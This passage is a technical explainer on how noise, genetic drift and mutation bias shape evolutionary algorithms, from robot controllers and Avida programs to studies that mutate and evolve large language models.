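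Noise changes this. If each test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, perhaps because the ground is slightly different every time, the worse robot wins about 47% of its tournaments against better ones. In tournaments of two, an agent that wins a fraction q of such contests has s = 2q − 1, so this robot leaves about 6% fewer copies, and its mutation reaches fixation among 20 robots with probability 0.014. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the worse robot wins 49.4% of the time and the probability rises to 0.040, close to the neutral 0.05. The mutation is equally harmful in all three cases, but selection against it is weaker when the tests are noisier. Averaging 25 tests per robot would reduce the error from 0.5 to 0.1, but would take 25 times as many tests. Noise also lowers the effective population size, because a robot that scores well by luck in one test may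 leave several copies.

In *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model*, Lengler and Ravi (2026) simulated agents whose true fitness was hidden from the algorithm. Mutations usually made the agents much worse, and the algorithm discarded whichever agent had the lowest noisy score. Strong noise slowed small populations by several orders of magnitude, but the gap closed quickly as the population grew. Without noise, a single agent made the fastest progress per test, because testing the offspring of inferior agents was mostly wasted effort. The proofs cover only the noise-free case, so the evidence on noise comes from the simulations.

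Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, proved results for a simpler problem, in which an algorithm maximises the number of 1s in a string of n bits and each test may misread some of the bits. With one parent and one offspring per round, the algorithm works only if misreadings are rare, about one every n/log n rounds. With a number of offspring proportional to log n, it tolerates a constant chance of misreading in every test and still finishes within a constant factor of the time it would take without noise. A string a thousand times longer needs only a few more offspring.

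*Let's Get Ready to Rumble* gives a less favourable estimate for genetic algorithms that use crossover. In its formula, the population size and the number of generations needed both grow by a factor of √(1 + noise variance/true fitness variance). If the noise variance is three times the true fitness variance, both double, so the algorithm needs four times as many tests.

More agents don't help every algorithm. *The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search* (2015) proves that if the noise is strong enough, an algorithm that adds one mutant at a time and removes the worst agent cannot solve the bit-counting problem efficiently without crossover, even if it retests every agent each round. The effect of noise also depends on the selection rule. *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem* (2016) cites a proof by Miller and Goldberg that noise doesn't change the strength of selection when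 each agent's chance of survival is proportional to its score. The errors then cancel out on average, whereas in a tournament they can reverse the result.

If scores are exact, elitism keeps the best score from falling, but it doesn't protect traits that the score doesn't measure. If a mutant ties with the elite and the algorithm lets it take the elite's place, the elite can drift from left-leading to right-leading. The rest of the population can drift in any case.

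When scores are noisy, elitism may protect the wrong agent. A mediocre robot that gets one very lucky score keeps its place for as long as the algorithm uses that score, and it can block offspring that are better. Antipov and colleagues avoid this by scoring the parent again in every round, and Such and colleagues retested their top networks for the same reason. But repeated scoring can also remove a good elite that happens to score badly in one round.

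### Muller's ratchet

The geneticist Hermann Muller noticed in 1964 that populations reproducing by copying alone can decline step by step. In any generation, some agents carry no harmful mutations, some carry one, some two, and so on. If the agents with none all die out by chance, the best remaining agents carry one. Without crossover, only a rare mutation that exactly reverses the damage could bring back a genome with no harmful mutations. The agents with one harmful mutation may then die out in turn. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet because it rarely reverses.

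The speed at which harmful mutations build up by chance depends on how many agents have none. If each copy gains U new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces fitness by a fraction s, selection takes about 1/s generations to remove a mutation, so the average agent carries U/s of them. If the number of mutations per agent follows a Poisson distribution, the expected number of agents with none in a population of N is N × e^(−U/s).

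With U = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the average agent carries two harmful mutations and about 13.5% of agents carry none. A population of 1,000 would have about 135 agents without harmful mutations, which are unlikely to all disappear at once, but a population of 20 would have fewer than three, and a few unlucky generations could remove them. Milder mutations make this loss more likely because selection takes longer to remove them. With s = 0.01, the average agent carries ten harmful mutations, and even a population of 1,000 would be expected to contain only 0.05 agents without any, so the ratchet turns almost continuously.

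Crossover can slow the ratchet, because two parents with faults in different places may produce a child with neither. Elitism stops the ratchet when scores are exact, because the best agent always survives. Cerf studied a related event in populations without elitism. In this event, which he calls a catastrophe, the whole population falls below a fitness level that a good part of it had reached. If selection is strong enough relative to mutation and crossover, the typical time before a catastrophe grows exponentially with population size.

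### The error threshold

A bigger population won't help if copying is too inaccurate. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit for self-copying molecules, and it applies to genetic algorithms too. Suppose that the best genome has L sites and leaves σ times as many copies as its rivals, and that each site mutates with probability μ per copy. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − μ)^L, or roughly e^(−Lμ). The best genome therefore leaves about σ × e^(−Lμ) perfect copies for each copy that a rival leaves. It can hold its place only if this number is greater than 1, which means:

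L < ln(σ)/μ

In Cerf's analysis, σ equals the tournament size. With tournaments of two and a mutation rate of 1% per site, the limit is ln(2)/0.01, or 69 sites. Reducing the mutation rate to 0.1% raises the limit to 693. Stronger selection helps much less, because the limit grows with the logarithm of σ. At the 1% mutation rate, tournaments of ten raise it only to 230. Crossover also breaks up good genomes, so with tournaments of two, a crossover rate of 50% or more puts the algorithm over the threshold even without mutation. Cerf warns that his results assume very large populations and may not apply to practical problems.

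Beyond the threshold, the algorithm still selects for the best genome whenever it appears, but mutation destroys it faster than selection can copy it. In Cerf's worst case, where only one genome is better than the rest, a single copy of that genome almost certainly disappears within a number of generations proportional to the logarithm of the population size. According to *Genomic mutation rates that neutralize adaptive evolution and natural selection* (2012), selection has almost no effect on large genomes by the time they reach the threshold.

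*On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2010) describes a test problem on which raising the mutation rate slightly past a similar threshold makes a manageable search grow exponentially longer with the problem's size. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) cites a related result for algorithms that discard all the parents each round. If each bit in a string of n bits mutates with probability 1/n, about 37% of copies have no mutations, so the algorithm needs more than 2.72 offspring per parent to avoid an exponentially long search on most problems. The five offspring per parent in the Khepera experiment would exceed that minimum.

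Small populations fail at lower mutation rates than Eigen's formula implies, because chance can also remove their few good genomes. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* examined this effect in one test problem, where the highest workable mutation rate rose with population size at first, then levelled off at about 2.8% per site. Above that rate, even very large populations almost never found the best solution.

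The formula concerns only changes that destroy the advantage, so a neural network with four million weights may meet these limits even when the operator adds noise to every weight. No copy is ever perfect, but a robot whose weights have all moved slightly may walk just as well. Whether the network meets the limits depends on the chance that a copy works as well as its parent, which depends on how the network responds to noise.

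### Survival of the flattest

If mutation keeps damaging copies, selection can favour genomes that tolerate damage over genomes that perform better. A 2001 experiment in Avida tested this with 40 ancestral programs. The researchers evolved two populations from each program for 1,000 generations, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. They then picked the 12 pairs with the largest difference in copying speed. In each pair, the program from the low-mutation population copied itself at least 50% faster than its counterpart, and in two pairs it was more than ten times faster.

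Wilke and Adami (2003) review the competitions within each pair in *Evolution of mutational robustness*. The fast program always won at low mutation rates, while the slow one always won at high rates and drove the fast one to extinction. In the one example they plot, the outcome switched at about 1.25 mutations per copy.

A program that copies itself slowly can outcompete a faster one if mutations are frequent and more of its own are harmless. Suppose one mutation in ten is harmless to program A, one in five is harmless to program B, and all the others are fatal. If half of all copies contain a mutation, 55% of A's copies and 60% of B's survive, so B needs to be only slightly slower than A to lose. If nearly every copy contains a mutation, about 10% of A's copies and 20% of B's survive. B then wins even if A copies itself one and a half times as fast, because 1.5 × 10% is 15%, which is less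 than B's 20%.

Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape, with similar genomes close together. A is on a tall, narrow peak, where most small genetic changes cause a steep drop in fitness. B is on a lower, flatter peak, hence the experiment's name, "survival of the flattest". All 12 pairs switched in the same direction, so chance does not explain the result. Selection favoured the average success of a program's whole family of mutants over the speed of the program itself. A designer who saw only that the programs had become slower might well blame drift.

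The programs could not become robust by growing longer. Wilke and Adami suggest that the programs' instructions evolved to be more fault-tolerant, with some redundancy and fewer highly optimised functions, but they admit that nobody understood in detail how this happened.

In *Selection for Fitness vs. Selection for Robustness in RNA Secondary Structure Folding*, Wilke found the same reversal in a simulation of RNA, a chain molecule built from four kinds of unit. But in the replicator model of *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, the narrow-peak types won all but one of their contests with the flat ones. The exception had an error threshold very close to the mutation rate in the contest, which suggests that flatness helps mainly when mutation is close to overwhelming selection.

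### Moving without changing

Many different genomes can produce the same phenotype. They form a neutral network if single mutations connect them, so that a population can move from one to the next without losing fitness.

Sumedha, Martin and Peliti, in *Population size effects in evolutionary dynamics on neutral networks and toy landscapes*, mapped the neutral networks of an RNA molecule 18 letters long, where the phenotype is the shape into which the molecule folds. Of the nearly three million sequences that could in principle form their target shape, about 38,000 do. These fall into three separate networks of 489, 5,784 and 31,484 sequences. A population that starts in the smallest network can't reach the others by single harmless mutations, however long it drifts.

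How a population moves depends mainly on Nμ, the population size multiplied by the chance of a mutation per copy. When Nμ is far below 1, one variant usually reaches fixation or disappears before the next appears, so the whole population shares one genome at a time and wanders over the network at random. Twenty agents with a 1% mutation rate have an Nμ of 0.2, so they come close to this. When Nμ is large, the population spreads over many genomes and gathers where the network is densest, because agents there lose fewer offspring to harmful mutations. On the largest RNA network, the average sequence has 12.1 harmless mutations out of a possible 54, but in a very large population the average rises to 15.4. Large populations therefore become more robust even though the score does not reward robustness, while small ones are mostly as robust as a sequence picked at random from the network.

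The copying scheme also affects the spread. Sumedha and colleagues tried a version in which every agent leaves one offspring and the algorithm draws random replacements only for those that die. The number of different genomes then grew in proportion to population size. Under ordinary random copying, with Nμ held constant, it grew only with the logarithm of population size.

Moving along a neutral network doesn't change a population's behaviour at the time, but it can affect which behaviours evolve later. Toussaint explains in *Self-adaptive exploration in evolutionary search* that two genomes with the same phenotype can have different sets of likely mutants. For example, two six-legged robots may walk identically even though one is a single mutation away from hopping and the other is ten mutations away. If hopping scores better, selection will spread it as soon as it appears, but it may appear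 only in a population that chance has already moved close to it.

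## Which way do mutations push when nothing selects?

Unlike drift, mutation usually pushes in a particular direction, even when the operator treats every part of the genome alike. For example, if a genome starts as 100 ones and the operator flips each bit with probability 0.01 per generation, the first copy loses one 1 on average and gains none, because there are no zeros to flip. Once 32 of the bits are zeros, a copy loses 0.68 ones on average and gains 0.32. Losses and gains balance only when half the bits are ones.

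If the share of ones is p, the expected share in the next generation is 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p). This brings the share 2% closer to one half each generation, so after t generations it is, on average:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^t

After 50 generations that gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.364, or about 68% ones. After 200 generations it gives 51%.

Population size does not appear in the formula because, when the algorithm picks parents at random, copying leaves the expected share of ones unchanged and only mutation changes it. A larger population makes the result more predictable. The average of 20 agents may be a few points above or below 68%, because most of them share recent ancestors, while the average of 1,000 agents will usually be within about a point of it.

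Mutation tends to move genomes towards an even mix of ones and zeros because far more genomes have a near-even mix than a lopsided one. Only one 100-bit string has 100 ones, but about 10²⁹ have exactly 50, and 96% of all such strings have between 40 and 60. A population that mutates without selection will almost certainly end up in that range. A biased mutation operator shifts the balance point. If a one were twice as likely to mutate into a zero as a zero into a one, the population would settle at one-third ones. Bullock's clipping rule has this kind of bias.

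### A control run from 1993

Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, observed this pull while evolving cellular automata. Each automaton was a ring of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, a table determined each cell's new value from its current value and those of its three neighbours on either side. The table had one entry for each of the 128 possible patterns of seven cells, so the genome was 128 bits long. The task was to turn every cell to 1 if more than half of them started as 1, and to 0 otherwise. This is difficult because each cell's new value depends on only seven cells.

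Norman Packard had earlier run a similar experiment, in which the evolved tables clustered at about 24% or 83% ones. He had placed the boundary between orderly and chaotic behaviour in such automata near those proportions, so he took the result as evidence that evolution favours that boundary.

Mitchell and colleagues started with 100 tables whose share of ones was spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each generation, the algorithm kept the best 50 unchanged and made the rest by crossover and mutation, flipping an average of 3.8 bits per child. They also did 30 runs without scoring, in which the algorithm chose the 50 survivors at random. This is a neutral control, like the one in Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment. By generation 10, most of the tables in these runs were close to an even mix of zeros and ones, and they clustered more tightly as the runs went on. About 97% of all possible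 tables have between 40% and 60% ones.

Mitchell and colleagues call the whole effect "drift", but genetic drift alone could not have caused it, because random copying would have taken some runs to mostly zeros and others to mostly ones. Mutation explains only part of the early movement. It changed only half the tables each generation, so on its own it would have removed about a quarter of a table's distance from an even mix in ten generations. Crossover probably caused most of the early movement, because the child of a table with many ones and a table with few usually has a number in between.

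For the first 30 generations, the runs with selection looked much like the control runs without it, except that the tables moved somewhat faster toward equal numbers of zeros and ones. Mutation and selection were both pushing the tables in that direction. The task treats zeros and ones alike, so a table that does it well should contain about as many of each. Without the control, it would have been easy to attribute the whole movement to selection.

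The selected runs split into two groups at about generation 35. In 14 of the 30, the population settled near 43% ones, and in the other 16 near 57%. The tables with fewer ones turned most of the ring to 0 unless it contained a large block of 1s, which they enlarged. Those with more ones did the reverse. The random runs never split, so selection must have caused it. None of the runs ended at Packard's proportions.

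### When most genomes give the same behaviour

Far more genomes may produce one behaviour than another, just as some mixes of zeros and ones can be arranged in far more ways than others. Mutation will then produce the first behaviour more often, even if every weight is equally likely to go up or down.

Mutation may have helped push the robots in *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) towards one behaviour. Eight small robots evolved in a pen with a lamp in the middle. Each robot broadcast mutated copies of its weights by infrared to any robot nearby. Robots that had often reached the lamp broadcast more, and those that had rarely reached it were more likely to accept what they received. In many runs the population converged on "looping", in which the robot always turns the same way but tightens or widens the curve depending on its light sensors. Watson and colleagues suggest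 that one reason may be that looping occupies a larger part of the search space than other behaviours.

Each robot's genome consists of four weights. Each of the two motors has a basic speed and a second weight, which the network adds to that speed when the left sensor receives more light than the right. The weights are whole numbers from −8 to 7, so there are 16⁴ = 65,536 possible genomes, few enough to count how many produce each behaviour. Which way a robot turns depends on which motor is faster. In 45,800 of the genomes, or 70%, the same motor is faster whichever sensor receives more light, so the robot always turns the same way. In another 20%, the direction depends on the sensors, and half of those robots turn away from the brighter side. The remaining 10% don't turn for at least one of the two sensor readings.

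If the weights changed at random, most of the robots would go round in circles, but this doesn't establish why the evolved robots did. Most robots that only turn one way are useless at finding a lamp, so what matters is how common looping is among the genomes that find it. Watson and colleagues also expected selection to favour looping, because it seemed to perform better. Their hand-designed robots steered left and right in turn, and overshot at high speed because they checked their sensors too rarely, whereas looping robots could drive faster. A third suggestion was that looping survives mutation better than other behaviours. They ran no experiment to separate these explanations, such as letting the robots send and accept weights regardless of how often they reached the lamp, to see whether looping still took over.

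### The decay of unrewarded functions

Mutations are more likely to break a working function than to restore a broken one, because few arrangements of instructions work. Suppose a program's ability to add two numbers depends on ten instructions, each with a 0.25% chance of changing per copy, and any change destroys the ability. If the ability gives no reproductive advantage, the chance that a line of descent still has it after 100 generations is 0.9975^1,000, or about 8%. A larger population would not slow this loss, because the rate at which neutral mutations become fixed doesn't depend on population size.

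An ability can also disappear because of selection, if the mutation that breaks it improves something that earns a reward. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy, and they call decay in the absence of selection mutation accumulation. They have long argued about which process made cave animals blind. Eyes may have decayed in the dark because selection no longer removed the mutations that damaged them, or selection may have favoured losing them. Darwin suggested that burrowing rodents benefit from losing their eyes because eyes get infected.

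Evidence from bacteria is mixed. Populations of *E. coli* that lived on glucose for 20,000 generations repeatedly lost the ability to use the same other nutrients, and researchers took this parallel loss as a sign of selection. But mutation bias would also produce parallel loss if some abilities are easier to break than others. *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms* (Ostrowski, 2005) examined 27 strains of *E. coli*, each with a first beneficial mutation for life on glucose. Most of these mutations also affected growth on other nutrients, but they generally improved it, so gains on glucose don't seem to weaken other abilities as a rule, at least in the first step.

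Ostrowski then studied the same question in Avida, and published the work with Charles Ofria and Richard Lenski in 2007. She evolved 100 populations from ten ancestral programs that could each perform several logic operations. The populations evolved in a world that rewarded only one operation, EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they match.

In Avida, an experimenter can tell the two kinds of loss apart by tracing an evolved program's whole line of descent and finding the mutation at which each function disappeared. If that mutation was neutral when it arose, the loss was due to chance. If it made the program fitter, selection may have spread it, and the loss was a side effect. Ostrowski compared the mutations associated with lost functions with the other mutations on the line of descent, to see whether one kind was overrepresented among the losses. She also repeated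 the evolution at higher and lower mutation rates, since chance losses should accumulate faster when mutations are more frequent. However, some steps in a line of descent contain several mutations, so a loss that looks harmless may have spread alongside a beneficial change.

The populations often lost unrewarded functions, but how much they lost depended greatly on the ancestor. Some unrewarded functions improved, and these often shared many instructions with EQU. A mutation in a shared instruction would probably damage EQU too, so selection would remove the mutation, and the unrewarded function would survive as a correlated response. In a further experiment, Ostrowski rewarded one function of a pair and either punished or ignored the other. Most functions could evolve independently, so sharing instructions gives a function some protection but doesn't guarantee that it will last.

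### Does neutral drift help to evolve programs?

Drift among neutral genomes could still be useful if it leads a population to genomes that can mutate into better ones. Researchers in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, have disagreed about how much this matters in practice.

Much of the argument concerns a method that Julian Miller helped develop, in which a genome lists a fixed number of logic gates and their connections. Many of the gates don't connect to the output, so mutations to them are neutral, and a mutant that scores the same as its parent can replace it. The unconnected gates can therefore change for many generations until a single mutation connects them and adds a new piece of circuit. In 2001 and 2002, Tina Yu and Miller reported that allowing neutral changes made evolution more likely to find a solution on several test problems.

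One of the test problems was parity, working out whether the number of 1s in the input is even. When the circuit may use only gates that test whether two bits match or differ, almost every wrong circuit is right in exactly half the cases, so the score cannot guide selection and the search is little more than random sampling. M. Collins replied in 2005 that random sampling of circuits without unconnected gates did considerably better than the neutral-gate method on a simplified version of the problem. The neutral-gate method found solutions less often than their share of all circuits would predict, so the genome format that allowed neutral drift had also biased the search against correct circuits.

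Collins's result is a good reason to compare any success credited to neutral drift with plain random sampling, but it doesn't show that neutral drift is useless on problems where scores guide the search. Neutral changes also aren't all alike. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Timothy Atkinson and colleagues that used rewrites designed to alter a program's form while preserving what it does, and these changed which programs evolution could reach afterwards.

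### Language-model mutations without selection

Gurkan and colleagues measured how programs change when a language model mutates them repeatedly without selection. The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a very small language. The language had tests for walls, hazards, resources or empty squares to the front, left or right, and actions for moving forward, turning or doing nothing. Programs could combine these instructions in sequences, loops and if-then choices.

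At each step, the model received the current program, the rules of the language and a one-line instruction to change the program. Any valid result became the next parent, whether or not it was an improvement. If the result was invalid, the model received the reason and had up to five more attempts. If those also failed, a second model took over. Each chain ran for 300 valid mutations.

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to run 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs of different sizes. For comparison, Gurkan and colleagues ran another 150 chains from the same three programs with a classical operator, which picks a random point in the program and replaces everything below it with randomly generated code. They limited how deeply the code could nest so that the classical programs could not keep producing new forms just by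 growing.

They counted how many different programs and how many different structures each chain contained. A program's structure is what remains when every action, direction, test and logical word is replaced by a placeholder. Changing "turn left" to "turn right" gives a new program with the same structure, while adding a loop gives a new structure.

The classical chains visited an average of about 270 programs and 143 structures. The median language-model chain visited only about ten structures. About 87% of the language-model chains visited fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps, as over 93% of the mutations in each returned to a structure already visited. About 71% visited fewer than 100 different programs.

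The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues picked four wordings that covered the range and ran 30 chains with each, all starting from the medium-sized program.

| Source of mutations | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Classical operator, three starting programs | about 270 | about 143 |
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
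| "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

With the best wording, the language model produced about as wide a variety of programs as the classical operator. But most wordings led to far less variety, and it was hard to predict which ones would. From the smallest starting program, five instructions to make slight changes produced only four different programs each, while an instruction to make "minor but meaningful" changes produced 41.

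The size of the starting program strongly affected how many different programs a chain visited. Gurkan and colleagues describe the effect of size as modest, which is true only of the number of structures. Of the 50 chains that began with the largest program, 35 visited at least 100 different programs, compared with five from the smallest and four from the medium one. A long program has more words to swap, so a chain can produce hundreds of versions without changing the structure much. The five instructions that each produced four programs from the smallest starting program produced between 155 and 241 each from the largest, but no more than seven structures.

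Some chains alternated between two programs for most of their length, with each mutation undoing the previous one. Others stayed close to one program for dozens of steps, then jumped to a quite different one and stayed there. Gurkan and colleagues note that other researchers have found similar two-step cycles when a language model repeatedly paraphrases a text.

The behaviour also varied between models. With the same four instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. Gurkan and colleagues tested two models with and without reasoning, and both explored more with it. They ran each of the seven models only once per instruction, so the ranking is less certain than the results for Gemini.

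They interpret this as convergence towards favoured regions, a form of mutation bias. In some chains, though, the model may have hardly changed the program. The 301 programs in a chain of 300 mutations include the starting program, so a chain with only one structure never left the one it began with. A low number of structures could come from a model that pulls every program towards a favoured form or from one that makes only trivial edits. The first would carry an evolving population away from its starting point, while the second would keep it there.

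The study also measured only the programs' structure, not their behaviour. Programs with the same structure can behave very differently, since swapping a test for walls with a test for hazards might send the agent into danger. An extra instruction to do nothing, on the other hand, can change a program's structure without changing what it does. Gurkan and colleagues left open how selection would interact with the bias, and whether the bias would appear in ordinary programming languages, which are far more common in models' training data.

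## What does repeated mutation do to a working neural network?

Each time the algorithm copies a neural network, Gaussian mutation changes every weight, but the copy usually behaves much like its parent. The small changes add up over many generations.

### One unit with 100 inputs

Suppose a unit in the six-legged robot's network has 100 inputs, each of size 1. The unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total lifts a leg. Mutation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. Some weights go up and others go down, so the changes partly cancel, and the total typically shifts by 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. Changes in successive generations also partly cancel, so after 100 generations each weight has typically moved by 0.1 and the total by 0.1 × √100 = 1.0.

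A shift of that size can flip a decision whose margin is smaller. If the total starts at 0.5, the chance that it is below zero is about 1 in 3.5 million after one generation, but about 31% after 100. If it starts at 2, the chance after 100 generations is only about 2%.

Small changes can compound in a deep network, where each layer feeds the next. In *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out that a change just after the inputs affects every later layer, while a change near the output affects few or none. If each layer increases the effect of an early change by a fifth, the effect is about 15 times as large after 15 more layers, but if each layer reduces it by a fifth, less than 4% remains.

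Recurrent networks feed their signals back in at the next time-step, so they apply the same weights repeatedly. If a unit multiplies its own signal by exactly 1 at each step, the signal stays the same throughout the robot's 400-step walk. If a mutation changes that weight to 1.01, the signal grows about 54-fold, and at 0.99 it shrinks to about 2% of its original size. Most networks cap their signals, which limits the growth, but a tiny change in one weight can still completely alter the robot's timing.

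### Behaviour that the score does not measure

These figures describe mutation without selection. With selection, robots that trip score badly and leave few offspring, so the parts of the network that control walking keep working. But suppose the original robot also stopped at ledges, and the test ground is flat. A mutation that weakens the stopping response doesn't lower the score, so selection doesn't remove it. After a few hundred generations, the robot's descendants may walk better than it did but no longer stop at ledges.

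The general argument is that selection stabilises only the behaviour the score measures. Other behaviour can drift and often decays, as unrewarded functions did in Avida.

The argument is weaker when the two behaviours share weights. Suppose walking depends on the unit's total when all 100 inputs are on, and only 90 of them are on at a ledge. Without selection, the ledge total would typically shift by 0.95 over 100 generations. If selection keeps the walking total constant, the ledge total shifts by only about 0.3, because any change in it must be offset by an opposite change in the total of the other ten weights. A smaller overlap gives less protection. If only 50 inputs are on at the ledge, selection on walking reduces the shift from 0.71 to 0.5.

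Sharing weights has the opposite effect when selection favours a change. If robots walk further when the full total is 2 higher, selecting for distance also raises the ledge total by about 1.8 on average. This correlated response can change the unmeasured behaviour much faster than chance would.

Robustness also limits this drift. A network with wide decision margins can undergo a lot of mutation before any decision changes, and evolution sometimes favours such robustness, as it did among programs in the "survival of the flattest" experiment. But selection favours robustness only in behaviour that affects the number of offspring. On flat ground, a fragile ledge response doesn't reduce a robot's number of offspring, so the response becomes more robust only if it happens to share weights with behaviour that affects the score.

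### Safe mutations

In 2017, researchers usually assumed that randomly changing thousands or millions of weights would probably break a network. Lehman and colleagues proposed adjusting the noise added to each weight according to how much that weight affects the network's outputs. Their method records the inputs that the parent receives during its test, then calculates how much each output would change if each weight changed slightly. Because this is a gradient of the outputs rather than the score, it shows which weights are sensitive but not which changes would help.

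The sensitivity of one weight, s, is

s = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₖ²)

where a₁ is the average size of the slope of the first output with respect to that weight, over all the recorded inputs, and so on for the k outputs. The operator divides the weight's noise by s. In a network with one output, noise of 0.01 becomes 0.001 for a weight with a sensitivity of 10, and 0.1 for a weight with a sensitivity of 0.1. Either change then moves the output by about 0.01.

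The researchers tested several versions of the method. In one task, a recurrent network with about 1,300 weights had to report whether a string of four bits contained an odd number of 1s. The gradient versions solved it in all 20 runs and were significantly faster than ordinary mutation, which solved it in 17. The researchers then mutated the finished networks 50 times with each operator. Safe mutations preserved more of the networks' performance than ordinary ones did, even in networks that had evolved under ordinary mutation.

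No version was best on every task. Calculating the average size of each slope is slow, so one faster version adds the slopes up with their signs, which lets positive and negative effects cancel. On a maze task, this version did no better than ordinary mutation with a 16-layer network, but it solved the maze significantly more often with networks of 32 to 101 layers and up to about a million weights. Lehman and colleagues could not say which features of a task determine the best version.

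Safe mutation protects only the behaviour that appears in the recorded inputs. If those inputs came from flat ground, a weight that matters only at a ledge would have a sensitivity near zero, and dividing the noise by that sensitivity would give the weight some of the largest noise in the network. Unless the designer caps the noise or adds ledges to the recorded inputs, the method could make behaviour that the inputs don't cover change faster.

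Lehman and colleagues also cite their companion study from the same year, which found that evolution strategies inherently favour a form of safe mutation. This protection comes from the blurred score that the method optimises, so it covers only what the score measures.

Scaling the noise proved unnecessary, even in much larger networks. Also in 2017, Such and colleagues evolved networks with four million weights using plain Gaussian noise, and Qiu and colleagues later did the same with language models of several billion weights. The trained language models tolerated the noise surprisingly well, despite the worry in 2017 that changing so many weights would wreck a network.

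### Random changes to a trained language model

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight of Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each model and tested them on reasoning tasks. The share of copies that beat the original rose steadily with model size, and on some tasks most copies beat it.

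If most random changes improve a score, the score can rise without selection. Experiments that evolve language models therefore need a neutral control to tell selection from drift, as the robot experiments do.

Gan and Isola tested 500 mutated copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. The copies' rankings on different tasks were also less similar in larger models. A population selected for mathematics could therefore get worse at chemistry by picking up changes that improve mathematics but harm chemistry.

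A smaller experiment suggests that the variety comes from earlier training. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves, then changed its weights at random. After training on many kinds of curve, the network continued the same line in different ways depending on the change, following the kinds of curve it had seen. The changes made little difference if it had trained only on straight lines. Each change was equally likely to raise or lower any weight, but earlier training determined which behaviours the changes brought out, which is a kind of mutation bias.

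Some of the improvement was superficial. Gan and Isola picked the 50 best of 3,000 copies of a 3-billion-weight model and took a majority vote, which answered 86.7% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. The correct answers included answers to problems that the original model had got wrong (12.3% of the whole set) and to problems where it had the right number but in a form that the automatic checker rejected (another 19.0%).

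In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains without changing any weights. A language model scores every possible next word before choosing one. They made each version by adding a fixed random number to each word's score, so that it slightly preferred some words throughout, then selected the best versions and took a vote as before. On 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 81.3% with 1,000 of these versions, compared with 80.7% for 5,000 versions with noisy weights. When both methods had 5,000 versions, the difference was statistically insignificant in 22 of 28 comparisons, and each method did better in three of the other six.

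A vote among varied answers from the unchanged model, with no selection, scored 77.7% on the same problems. Much of the benefit therefore came from voting, which a single evolved model doesn't do. Averaging the selected networks' weights into one network scored 62.0%, slightly worse than the original model.

Dufour and colleagues also show mathematically that small weight changes mainly shift the scores of possible next words. Their results suggest that random mutation first changes which words a language model tends to choose, which could alter the format or tone of its answers well before it damaged the model's knowledge. They don't rule out specialised networks near the original.

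### Do evolution strategies make language models forget?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns a new task. Abdi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown, a number puzzle, and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description. When they trained the model with an evolution strategy, its HellaSwag score fell by about 10% from its best value. The score kept falling even after the Countdown score had almost stopped improving, at about 200 rounds. When they used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

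That is the pattern to expect if the weights keep wandering after the score has little left to teach. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* provides a formula for the wandering. If a weight has no effect on the score, averaging over N copies leaves pure noise with a standard deviation of 1/√N. With a step size of α, the weight moves by about α/√N per round, and after T rounds its typical distance from the start is

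α × √(T/N)

With the study's settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30, T = 100), the formula gives a movement of about 0.0014 per weight. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of weights gives the distance moved by the whole model. For four billion weights, that is about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. After 400 rounds, the formula gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0. A random walk would produce almost all of this movement, even though the model had learned four tasks by then.

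This drift depends on population size, unlike the drift of such weights in a genetic algorithm. The centre averages the noise of all its copies, so using 120 copies instead of 30 would halve the distance it drifts.

The four tasks were Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, in that order. The table shows how well the models still solved Countdown after training on the other three. The Qwen figures are averages of three runs, and each Llama figure is from a single run.

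| Model and method | Countdown after its own training (%) | After three more tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, evolution strategy | 74.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, evolution strategy | 37.4 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO | 37.8 | 40.3 |

The study describes the evolution strategy as comparatively stable at 100 rounds per task, but the Llama model lost nearly half its Countdown score. The Qwen runs' final scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. At 300 rounds per task, the Qwen model lost much more of what it had learned earlier.

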